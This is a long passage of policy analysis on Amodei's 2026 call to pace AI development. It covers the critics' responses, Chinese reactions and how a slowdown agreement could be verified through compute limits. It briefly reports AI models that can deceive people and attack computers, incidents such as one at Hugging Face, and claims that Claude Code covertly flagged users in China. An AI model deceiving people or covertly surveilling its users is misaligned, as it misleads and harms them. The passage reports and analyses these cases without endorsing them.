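The biggest change in Amodei's views since January was on whether AI companies should slow down. He still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive people or attack computers. Studying them to prevent such behavior would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026 can do these things, so researchers can learn from watching them. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

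Amodei also gave China a larger place in his plans. His June essay on AI policy did not mention talks between Washington and Beijing, but three months later, coordination with authoritarian governments was one of his three steps. Although he was now asking governments to attempt a broad agreement, he does not seem to have become much more optimistic that they would reach one. In an interview with CBS News after the September essay came out, Shultz reports, Amodei granted only that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make bioterrorism weapons. He had made the same exception in January.

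Anthropic still did not want to slow down alone. The company had said earlier that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider public discussion that was missing. In September it promised unilaterally to admit evaluators, who can observe a company's pace but cannot set it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, quoted that earlier statement in his commentary on the essay, and doubted that the proposed measures would address the danger Amodei described.

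Anthropic's view of the American lead barely changed. In May, the company had warned that the chance to "lock in that lead" might not last. In early 2025, Amodei had told ChinaTalk that a two-year lead would let Americans spend six months making their systems safe. His September essay used that idea to set a limit on any American slowdown.

### How much time the lead could buy

Amodei wants one or two extra years, but most estimates from the summer of 2026 put American companies' lead over Chinese developers at four to nine months. The companies could therefore get the time he wants only if Chinese developers slowed down too, either because of the restrictions or by agreement.

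A simple calculation shows how much the restrictions would have to slow China. Suppose China is six months behind and both countries are advancing at the same speed. If American developers at full speed would reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months, Chinese developers would reach it in 30. If the Americans took an extra year, they would reach it in 36 months, and China would reach it first unless its pace fell by about 17%. The table gives the required slowdown for different cases. The distances to the dangerous level are invented.

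| Extra time for American safety work | Dangerous level 12 months away | Dangerous level 24 months away |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 25% | 17% |
| 2 years | 50% | 38% |

These reductions would only produce a tie, the situation Amodei told ChinaTalk he feared most. If the dangerous level were 24 months away, China's pace would have to fall by 23% for the Americans to take an extra year and still arrive three months ahead. The reductions would also have to start immediately and come on top of whatever the existing controls achieve.

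The last condition is the hardest to meet. Amodei expects his measures to widen the lead over three to five years, but his botnet scenario is only 6 to 12 months away. Chinese companies can keep using the chips they already have, so a tighter embargo would take time to have its full effect. Measures against distillation could work sooner, and an American slowdown would leave Chinese developers with less capable American models to copy. Nobody has shown that these effects would cover the whole difference, though they might cover part of it.

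Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks the shortfall is much larger. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a response to Amodei's November essay, he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems' help. He thinks no plausible American lead would last that long, so an agreement with China is probably necessary.

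Lifland also proposes a different order of steps from Amodei, who would restrict China first and slow down only as far as the lead over China allows. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing, and Washington would look for ways to slow China down.

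Lifland's plan gives Chinese leaders better evidence of American intentions, because the United States would give something up by pausing. But a complete pause would use up a six-month lead in six months, while SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate. American negotiators would need a quick agreement from a Chinese government that knew they were running out of time. Amodei's plan avoids that deadline but gives China less reason to believe that the United States will ever stop at a shared limit.

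The disagreement therefore depends in large part on how much time safety work requires. Better controls might provide much of the time Amodei wants if he is right that a year or two would help a great deal. If Lifland is right, they would provide only a small part of the time needed, and damaging the chances of an agreement would be a much more serious mistake. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence makes Amodei's shorter estimate harder to rely on.

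### Asking for help from a "grave danger"

The day after the essay appeared, Bauschard objected that Amodei had not explained what it means to lead in AI. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other used AI in more factories, hospitals and government offices. China could have better robots while the United States had better military software. Bauschard thinks a lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other. Chinese AI that could break into American weapons systems without American AI being able to detect or stop it would be a serious advantage, unlike a slightly higher score on a general test.

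To turn a better model into a better drone force, to use Amodei's example, a country needs minerals, factories, energy, trained engineers and military units that know how to use the drones. Bauschard also notes that by available estimates the United States has more than ten times as many data centers as China, though sources count them differently. A small Chinese lead in models would not obviously let China dominate other countries. In June, Amodei compared a technological gap to marines fighting medieval swordsmen, but he was imagining a lead of three years.

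Amodei could answer that AI which speeds up research would also improve drones, factories and cyberattacks, so a lead in models might soon become a lead in everything else. That is possible, but he would need to say how soon, because his case for limiting a slowdown assumes that even a small Chinese lead would be dangerous.

Shultz objects more to Amodei's tone and role. He thinks the founder of a technology company should not recommend American foreign policy, especially in ways that inflame relations with the country whose help matters most. He points out that Amodei cheerfully told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China", and he questions the word "even" in Amodei's remark about bioterrorism, "Even the Chinese don't want that."

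He also says Amodei implies without evidence that people in China do not care about losing control of AI, and he rejects the claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" this risk. In the week after the essay, OpenAI disclosed six more examples of concerning behavior by its models. Amodei also contradicts the claim in the essay itself, where he says that incidents like the one at Hugging Face had happened across the industry. Chinese developers do publish fewer safety results than the best American companies, which supports a weaker version of Amodei's warning.

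Shultz goes too far in charging that the United States is the only country now relying on AI for military dominance, and he concedes that China's army has probably adopted AI in alarming ways. But Chinese officials who read that AI-driven drones would let China dominate democracies will also notice that Amodei's company, Anthropic, supplies the American military.

#### Hostile descriptions and public opinion

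In a letter published by The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci argues that it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called it authoritarian and a grave danger. He also worries that the essay's language could make Western countries less willing to cooperate with China, even if everything Amodei says about it is true.

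According to Falcucci, a study found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public more opposed to working with them against common threats. He does not name the study or say how large the effect was. If the finding is sound, Amodei's warnings about China would have helped to make his own third step less popular with Americans, however Beijing reacts. A president who wanted an agreement on AI would have to defend it to voters and Congress, and both would be harder to persuade after years of such warnings.

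As Falcucci acknowledges, the study concerned the public, not political leaders. Leaders have advisers and secret intelligence, and they can negotiate in private before they have to persuade anyone. They can also change public opinion, as President Reagan did when he took back his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire. The study therefore cannot show whether a president would refuse a deal, and it provides no information about Chinese leaders, who do not face competitive elections. It also cannot show how much one more essay would matter to readers who have already heard many warnings about China.

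Falcucci thinks Amodei's case for export controls may be sound, but he objects to opening a proposal for partnership with the controls and the threat from China. He would start with the dangers both countries share. Amodei could follow this advice without giving up any restrictions, but he might lose some of the readers in Washington who listen to him because he takes a hard line on China, though that line has not persuaded the president.

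### Objections to slowing down at all

Two days after the essay came out, Trump called demands that his administration slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to the Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026).

Amodei designed his limit to prevent that. But it works only if American companies know how large their lead is, and in the summer of 2026 estimates ranged from almost nothing to nine months. If companies planned around a nine-month lead when the real lead was four months, China could be ahead before anyone noticed. Anthropic believes Chinese companies now keep their best models to themselves, which would make the lead harder to measure. Trump's fear is more reasonable as a warning about misjudging the lead than as a description of what Amodei proposed.

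Elliot Leavy agrees with Trump and calls slowing down "an act of painful self-sabotage". In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), written for the British website UnHerd, he argues that a country can win in AI either by making the open-weight model everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both.

Leavy's evidence is better for the first. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. Leavy worries that developing countries are coming to depend on Chinese AI. As he reads the plan, Amodei wants inspectors in every laboratory, tests before release, and an owner who can withdraw a model that goes wrong. Inspection and testing are compatible with an open-weight release because both can happen before the developer publishes the model, but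 nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

In a related accusation, which People's Daily repeated from the BBC, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate enormous power in Anthropic. Stricter rules for open-weight models would help a company that sells closed ones, but the safety concern is also real. An American rule would not apply to the Chinese models that most worry Leavy. If it discouraged American companies from releasing open models, Chinese ones might become more popular without the world becoming safer, and only an agreement that included China would avoid this.

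Leavy's second argument assumes that whoever reaches superintelligence first wins. If the first developer cannot control its system, the result could be a disaster for its own country as well as for everyone else. Amodei wants the United States to get there first and to be able to control what it builds. Critics who reject any delay have to explain why American companies will be ready to do that in time without one, and the Hugging Face incident suggests they might not be.

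Leavy and Bauschard disagree about almost everything else, but both doubt that the best closed model is a good measure of who is ahead. Leavy looks at how many people use open models, and Bauschard looks at factories, energy and weapons. If they are right, Amodei is using the wrong measure to decide how long American companies can slow down without falling behind.

### Who would enforce the pace

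Dave Karpf wants someone other than the AI companies to restrain them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei believes what he writes and agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he thinks Amodei puts his business ahead of his concern about the danger, because Anthropic was beating its competitors commercially and preparing to go public. Altman had just said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's own offering.

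Karpf mainly criticizes the comparison with banks. Supervisors can work inside a bank because the government requires the bank to admit them and can punish it heavily for breaking the rules. An evaluator invited by a company has no such power. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If AI companies paid them as much as their own engineers, the evaluators would depend on the business they were judging. If they earned a fifth as much for similar work alongside those engineers, many would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He thinks the relationship would probably resemble the one between Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books.

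Amodei did ask governments to require evaluators at other companies, so he was not relying entirely on voluntary action. Karpf replies that Amodei wants the government to make everyone adopt Anthropic's existing practices, which would give Anthropic an advantage. He prefers rules that the industry has not designed. For example, he mentions an idea from the former regulator Lina Khan that the Federal Trade Commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

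Karpf's objection is about American regulation, but it also matters for an agreement with China. Amodei says evaluators would make a promise to slow down verifiable. If a company can dismiss its evaluators whenever it likes, American officials have little reason to rely on their reports, and Chinese officials have even less. Inspectors with legal powers would give Beijing somewhat better evidence. American officials would also have a stronger case for inspections in China if the law already required them at American companies.

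Other commentators thought a slower pace would be convenient for the companies. In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote that pacing might be sincere but would also give leading developers time to deal with "overhangs", the imbalances that rapid progress in models creates (Thompson, 2026). Reed Albergotti similarly suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions of dollars on a race to build the largest models might not be the best sales pitch (Albergotti, 2026). Mok also thought financial and political interests were involved, though he did not doubt that the executives were worried.

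These motives are a reason to inspect the companies closely, but they do not make a slowdown a bad idea. If slowing down also made companies more money, they might be more likely to keep an agreement to do it. They would have much less reason to keep it if a single company could gain by breaking it.

### The case for protecting the lead

Amodei's defenders can answer most of his critics with an argument about American politics. Washington will not accept a slowdown that lets China take the lead, and China will not slow down just because American companies do. American companies can therefore slow down only if they are far enough ahead to keep their lead while doing so, which means a slowdown depends on the restrictions that look hostile to China.

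The September reactions support the first part of this argument. Trump attacked the idea of a slowdown by warning about China, and Beijing dismissed the essay as fearmongering. Leicht and Singer wrote that the government would have to agree that pacing was desirable, remove legal obstacles to coordination among companies, and write the industry's agreement into law so that nobody could break it. Leicht doubted this would happen, because Trump was not interested and Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. He added that the risk would barely fall if even one major developer refused to take part.

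Trump rejected a plan that included protections for the American lead. Amodei had promised that American companies would stay ahead, asked for stricter chip controls and quoted Trump's treasury secretary, but Trump still called the demand for a slowdown a conspiracy. Protecting the lead may be necessary to win political support in Washington, but it was not enough in September 2026. Another president or a serious accident might change that.

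The argument also assumes that China's refusal is fixed, but Singer thinks Beijing's position may change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. On that view, the lead gives American companies time to work on safety until Beijing is ready to talk. Singer also thinks China's rejection of pacing partly reflected its fierce opposition to American efforts to contain its economy. If so, the chip controls meant to provide time for an agreement were one reason China rejected pacing.

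## Reception in China, September 2025 to autumn 2026

Four groups in China responded to Anthropic during this period, and some could speak more freely than others. Ministry spokespeople state the government's position. State media choose their own tone and subjects but do not contradict that position. Policy scholars advise officials and meet foreigners at unofficial talks, where they can be franker than in a newspaper interview. Engineers at AI companies post on personal accounts, where they have to consider both the censors and their employers.

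Anyone in these groups who privately supported American chip controls would have had good reasons to keep quiet, so the lack of public support is weak evidence of what people think. Many people repeated warnings about AI itself, which are much safer to repeat in China.

### From the ownership rule to the distillation dispute

Chinese engineers were arguing with Amodei before Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies in September 2025. One of them wrote a rebuttal of his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, published in English in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. The engineer argued that export controls might change the pace of competition but could not decide its outcome, and that China would not be locked out. Amodei later wrote that the controls could hold China back for only a few years. The two therefore disagreed more about whether the delay was worthwhile than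 about how long it would last.

Some developers responded practically to the ownership rule. DataFunTalk's *When Claude Leaves China* called the rule a direct blow to companies that relied on Claude, then asked which Chinese models could replace it and what opportunities this would create for those models.

The physicist Yao Shunyu did not work for a Chinese employer, so he could speak more freely than most. He left Anthropic after less than a year and joined Google DeepMind. According to the newsletter asiabits, he wrote in a blog post that a key reason was Anthropic's description of China as an "adversarial nation", along with its ban on Chinese-owned subsidiaries. This is some of the clearest evidence that Anthropic's language has done harm. But Yao also objected to the ban, and he moved to another American developer, so he seems to have objected to Anthropic in particular.

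Amodei's harshest writing about the Communist Party did not always get a hostile reception. The day after *The Adolescence of Technology* appeared in January 2026, AI Era, an influential account on the messaging app WeChat, published a summary of it. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) calls the summary faithful and earnest. It included his warnings about AI and described him as "gentle and elegant". A summary for mainland Chinese readers could hardly have dwelt on his comments about the Party, but its author evidently thought the rest of the essay deserved attention.

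The mood was worse in February, after Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models on an industrial scale. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that many Chinese outlets compared the company to a thief crying "thief", saying it had trained its own models on internet data without permission. The technology site 36Kr suspected Anthropic of using the Chinese threat to help itself in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's safety restrictions. Chinese social media users enjoyed the irony when, within days, President Trump barred the company from federal contracts and his defense secretary threatened it with the "supply chain risk" label that Washington had used for Huawei.

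A columnist on the Chinese news site Guancha was more generous, arguing that Amodei worried mainly about "capability proliferation", meaning the spread of dangerous abilities, and was not hostile to any particular nation. As evidence, the columnist noted that Anthropic had criticized Chinese companies but had also refused to give the American military unlimited use of its models. This reading is close to what Amodei says about himself, so at least some Chinese commentators understood his position and could explain it in print. The columnist still thought Anthropic had contributed to the American narrative of competition with China.

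### Mythos, the May paper and Claude Code

Claude Mythos Preview had worried Chinese officials, but they were guarded in public. When a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry on May 7 about plans for AI talks at the Beijing summit, it said it had no information. Geopolitechs was more hopeful, suggesting that Mythos might push governments to negotiate, as the Cuban missile crisis and the Chernobyl disaster had pushed them to negotiate on nuclear safety.

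In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Liang and Hu (2026) called Anthropic's May paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that Anthropic had recommended tougher measures instead of dialogue. Anthropic did support dialogue in the paper, but so briefly that a reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude that talks were not a priority.

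In July China's industry ministry said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send users' locations and identifying information to remote servers without their consent. Gizmodo reported similar complaints on Reddit, where users said the tool appeared to covertly flag people in China or with ties to Chinese AI labs. If the ministry was describing the same feature, Anthropic had probably added it to enforce its ban on Chinese companies using Claude. Enforcing the ban would then have given Chinese officials a plausible complaint about American surveillance.

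Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, repeated the ministry's warning in a commentary on August 30. The account praised Anthropic's "astonishing technical capabilities" and said that 47% of American developers used Claude Code, but then asked how a company so sure it was saving humanity had come to stand for surveillance and hegemony. Much of the commentary's evidence came from American critics of Anthropic.

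### What the ministries said in September

On September 9 a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called an advisory from three American security agencies further evidence of technological hegemony, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The agencies had just accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation. Amodei's new essay appeared three days after the ministry's remark, and on September 14 Stan mistakenly reported that the ministry had called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The Global Times mentioned the ministry's statement again in its report on the essay, which may have caused the mistake.

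Given the date, the spokesperson was answering the American government, not Amodei. Otherwise, the remark would be the best evidence that Beijing treats a private executive's writing as American policy.

In the same statement, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the spokesperson recalled that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI and said China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" on the basis of equality. The spokesperson also said China would take countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. A longer account, Hong Kong China News Agency's *中方：美方指控中企AI蒸餾於事無憑於法無據* (2026), adds that the spokesperson said new risks kept emerging in the industry and hoped the United States would meet China halfway.

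The Foreign Ministry responded to the essay when a reporter asked about it at a regular press conference on September 14. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and that all parties should work together. In *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, Castillo and Chan (2026) do not report that Guo threatened to cancel the meeting between Trump and Xi planned for September 24, or that he said whether China would consider slowing down.

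The official transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, begins with Xi's trip to New Delhi that weekend for a summit of BRICS, a group of large developing economies. Xi proposed an initiative on open-source AI and said China would help set up an open-source AI community for BRICS countries. He was promising other countries more access to AI on the same weekend that Amodei asked the world to slow down. A pacing agreement that restricted open-weight models would require Xi to take back some of that promise.

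Chinese officials also worry about AI. Castillo and Chan note that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. The Chinese word for "security" also means "safety", and the minister may have had spies and unrest in mind as much as runaway AI. Still, wanting such a system gives the minister some reason to discuss the risks with the country that has the most advanced models.

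### The Global Times and its three experts

The Global Times is a tabloid owned by People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. In an editorial on September 13, it called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. Its news report counted 12 mentions of China in the essay. Amodei had called China "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities", but the report quoted only the last part, which left out "autocratic" and made it seem that he had put China ahead of every other country.

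The report quoted three experts, whose arguments differed. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, called Amodei's rhetoric hostile and groundless. He thought it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. He also said that Amodei's position reflected the views of American officials who want to contain China's AI development. If Xiang is right about that, Amodei is expressing American policy more than causing it, and gentler essays from Anthropic would not change much.

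Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, said that Chinese open-source models were challenging Anthropic on cost, performance and popularity with developers, and that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models and technology to protect his business. This is partly right, since less distillation and fewer chips would probably weaken those competitors. But Anthropic also gave up sales when it barred Chinese-owned customers, so protecting its business cannot be the whole explanation.

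Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said technology companies benefit in the short term from making AI seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. He argued that once people believe AI will decide national security, they regard an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", which raises the company's value and political importance and makes it harder for competitors to enter the market. But he also said people should take AI's long-term risks seriously.

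Becoming strategically important has had drawbacks for Anthropic that Liu Shaoshan did not mention. In June 2026, for example, Washington restricted foreign access to its models. An executive who cared only about the company's value might have preferred less government attention.

Xiao and Liu Shaoshan doubted Amodei's motives, as American critics such as Karpf did. None of the three said that China should refuse to negotiate. They were speaking to a newspaper whose editors had already formed a view of the essay, so it might not have printed any praise they gave. The report also appeared in English for foreign readers.

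A few days earlier, the Global Times had treated warnings from Anthropic very differently. On September 10, the website Guangming Online carried a Global Times report with an alarming headline, which relayed three Anthropic researchers' fears that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) includes a translation of the report.

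The comparison suggests that the state press would have been more sympathetic to Amodei if not for what he wrote about China. It does not show whether the press was reacting to his language or his policies, because the essay contained both.

### A DeepSeek engineer

The most widely read Chinese attack on Anthropic that month was an essay by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who was himself worried about AI. Liu works on kernels, the small programs that run AI calculations efficiently on chips. He published the essay on his personal WeChat account on September 13, after DeepSeek released a new model. Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

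Liu Shengyu thought AI would probably write kernels as well as he could within six months to a year. He expected he would then have to supervise AI agents to stay employed, a job he compared to piloting a robot. He imagined two futures. In one, which he called communism, AI makes everyone much better off. In the other, which resembles the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, a few companies control most resources and only a small minority can use the best AI.

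He continued to work on AI because he saw no point in stopping alone. He wrote that even if he sabotaged DeepSeek's training, other companies would still develop their models and end his career just the same, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Amodei had made nearly the same argument in January, and each man regards the other's company as a reason to stay in a race he would rather avoid.

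Liu Shengyu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make advanced AI cheap and open to everyone. He wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, though he admitted he was being dramatic. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent but thinks Liu probably considered it fair, given what Amodei has said about the Chinese system. Amodei had made his own nuclear comparison in January, about North Korea.

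The post had more than 100,000 views within two days, according to the South Korean news report *중 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"* (Park, 2026). In a second post, Liu Shengyu said that he had not set out to write about how unlikable Anthropic was, and that the opinions were only his own.

He had some freedom to write as he did, but he cut short his description of the communist future because he worried that censors would block it. Five days later the post was still online, and several prominent outlets had covered it sympathetically, including the state-owned Yicai. DeepSeek had neither supported him publicly nor asked him to take the post down. An engineer who had praised Amodei's case for chip controls might have been treated worse.

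Most of the comments Zhang found on the post and on Chinese sites popular with technology workers supported him. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist", and others dismissed Amodei's warnings about AI as alarmism. Zhang thinks China's engineers are starting to conclude that American AI developers are motivated only by anti-Chinese ideology. She writes that until recently these engineers believed they shared their American counterparts' hopes for technology and practical approach to business.

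Online comments are a poor sample of what engineers think, since angry people post more and censors remove some opinions. But if Zhang is right, this reaction could damage Amodei's own plans the most. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that cooperation would probably come through contacts between researchers. Engineers who think he is hostile to China have less reason to talk to his staff or to believe what Anthropic publishes about dangerous models.

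The essay also shows a disagreement that politer language would not resolve. Liu Shengyu fears that a few companies will control AI, and he wants the best models released openly to prevent this. In his view, a deal limiting such releases would make that outcome more likely. Amodei shares some of his fear of AI companies but wants to address it through laws and outside oversight.

### Beijing's analysts and advocates of cooperation

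According to Zhang, policy analysts in Beijing misread Amodei differently from the engineers. They follow the same American blogs and debates as their counterparts in Washington, but tend to look for commercial motives or a coordinated plot against China. They often miss how sincerely some Americans hold their beliefs and how much Americans disagree with one another. When Zhang explained Amodei's worldview to a Chinese acquaintance at a conference in Seoul, the acquaintance could hardly believe that there was nothing more to it than a commitment to democracy.

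If Zhang is right that these analysts see Amodei's warnings as a sales pitch, a more polite tone would do little to reassure them. They might be more persuaded if Anthropic acted against its own interests, for example by letting independent experts publish damaging findings about its models.

Some prominent Chinese experts are willing to discuss safety cooperation. Geopolitechs reports that US Senator Bernie Sanders publicly invited Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to discuss AI safety and US-China cooperation. Concordia AI has done more practical work, including tests for loss of control that DeepSeek commissioned in 2026. While one of its engineers was attacking Anthropic, DeepSeek was working with people who share some of Anthropic's concerns about AI's dangers.

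None of the three seems to have said publicly that Anthropic's stance weakens their position at home. They might believe it but not say so, since complaining would draw attention to disagreements within China. The argument is still plausible but has little direct support.

The closest evidence comes from Geopolitechs, which reports that many Chinese policy analysts find it hard to trust American safety proposals while the United States treats China as a strategic rival, describes the competition as zero-sum and tightens restrictions on chips and computing power. Anthropic contributes to all three, but the American government makes the rules. Geopolitechs adds, from its author's experience of unofficial talks, that discussions quickly lose touch with reality when people start by assuming the other side is evil.

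### What the replies reveal about a deal

Chinese officials objected to export controls before Anthropic publicly argued for them. They complained about American restrictions at the Geneva talks, five months before Amodei published his entente strategy, and would almost certainly have made the same complaint in 2026 if he had never written about China.

This also makes hostile replies a poor guide to whether Beijing would sign an agreement. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing would refuse any deal on AI, and that Beijing would respond angrily to an essay like Amodei's 95% of the time if it were unwilling to deal and 85% of the time if it were willing. An angry response should then raise the observer's estimate of the chance of refusal only to about 32%.

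Cancelling talks would be much stronger evidence. If Beijing would cancel half the time when unwilling and only 5% of the time when willing, a cancellation would raise the estimated probability that it is unwilling from 30% to about 81%, and going ahead with the talks would lower it to about 18%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why China's actions in negotiations matter more than its spokespeople's wording. There is no sign that Beijing called off talks because of the essay, and the White House took its steps toward a hotline in the same month.

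China's willingness to talk about AI safety does not mean it is willing to slow AI development. Specialists interviewed in Derek Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) gave reasons for this reluctance that have little to do with Anthropic. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that American AI experts treat each new incident as a clue to how close AI is to matching people at everything. China's leaders mostly see AI as a way to improve many industries, so an incident like the July attack on Hugging Face may alarm them less.

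Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another specialist Derek Thompson interviewed, thinks Chinese companies are more serious about building such AI than most people believe. He said they see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on security and on making AI do what people intend. A company that expects to borrow the solution has less reason to slow down while others look for it, but it might reconsider if American developers showed convincingly that they did not have a solution yet.

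Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute thinks each country wants to keep the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. She told Castillo and Chan that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington restricted China's access to the most advanced computing power. China would have the same question even if Amodei had described the country in friendly terms.

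The Chinese reactions therefore provide little evidence that Anthropic's language prevents a deal between governments, but better evidence that it has made some researchers and engineers less willing to trust the company. Those people do not decide China's foreign policy, but officials would need their advice on whether American warnings were true.

Chinese officials could welcome Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators while remaining hostile to Anthropic and without accepting anything he says about China. The promise goes some way toward the audits of American companies that China had signaled it wanted two weeks earlier.

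## What a deal would have to check, and what export controls do to it

An agreement to slow AI development would last only as long as each government believed the other was keeping it. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know. He explained by asking, if America paused, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses his answer to illustrate the assurance dilemma, in which two rivals could both gain from a deal but neither can be sure the other will keep its word. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

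Amodei has given few details about how anyone would check on China. Other writers published much more specific proposals in the second half of 2026. Export controls would make some of them easier to carry out and others harder.

### What an agreement would limit

The simplest thing to limit is training compute, the total number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. Inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run, without seeing the model. But two models trained with the same compute can differ a lot in capability. A limit on capability is closer to what governments care about, but inspectors would need to test the models to check it.

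Governments could also limit how much companies use AI to do AI research, which Amodei fears could outpace human understanding. This is the hardest limit to check from outside, because a data center where AI is designing the next model looks much like one where AI is writing software for customers.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project turned these ideas into four options for American law, and said they were also promising for an international deal:

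- a temporary pause, during which companies could use their chips only to run existing models for customers
- quotas, for example at least 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company must publish, which leaves 5% for everything else
- a rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months
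- a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which outside assessors would estimate

Publication would save auditors from deciding what counts as safety research, because a company that used its safety quota to make models more capable would be giving the results to its competitors. AI Futures Project considers the risk ceiling the best option in principle, but it seems the least suitable for a deal with China. Both governments would have to accept the same assessors' opinion about something nobody knows how to measure. The example figure is also high, because a company that stayed just under it for a year would run a risk of about 11%.

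The Institute for Progress prefers a conditional limit. Companies would slow down only once automated AI research crossed a threshold that governments had set in advance, and would then move chips and staff to safety research or to serving customers. The institute warns that without better verification, "pacing" could end up meaning a pause. If inspectors can tell only whether a data center is running, the only limit governments can agree on is shutting it down. David (in Somerville) (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, writing that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites.

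### The chips behind one large training run

Suppose an agreement banned training runs of 10²⁷ operations or more, where an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice, would need help from a great many others to finish such a run in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

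10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 290,000 chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of China's total. That implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also estimates that Google owns about 5 million, a quarter of the world's total, and that the five largest American cloud companies together own 71%.

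| | Stock at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share needed for one run |
|---|---|---|
| China | about 2 million | 15% |
| Five largest US cloud companies | about 14 million | 2% |
| World | about 20 million | 1.5% |

These shares will shrink quickly as companies install more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If China's stock only doubled in 2026, a run would need about 7% of it.

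On the 2025 figures, a forbidden training run would require a Chinese developer to use one in seven of the country's chips for more than three months, while an American developer would need only one in fifty of the chips the five companies own. Beijing would therefore need more sensitive monitoring than Washington, although American politicians worry mostly about Chinese cheating. Tighter export controls would widen this difference. American courts, journalists and employees would make up for some of it if Chinese officials were willing to rely on them.

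Chinese developers also rent chips abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an estimate based on Epoch AI's data, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. If China can use all of these as well as its own chips, one run needs 11% of the total at the low estimate and less than 3% at the high one. The Institute for Progress reports that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Inspectors who visited only data centers in the United States and China would have missed that run.

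### How better algorithms weaken the limit

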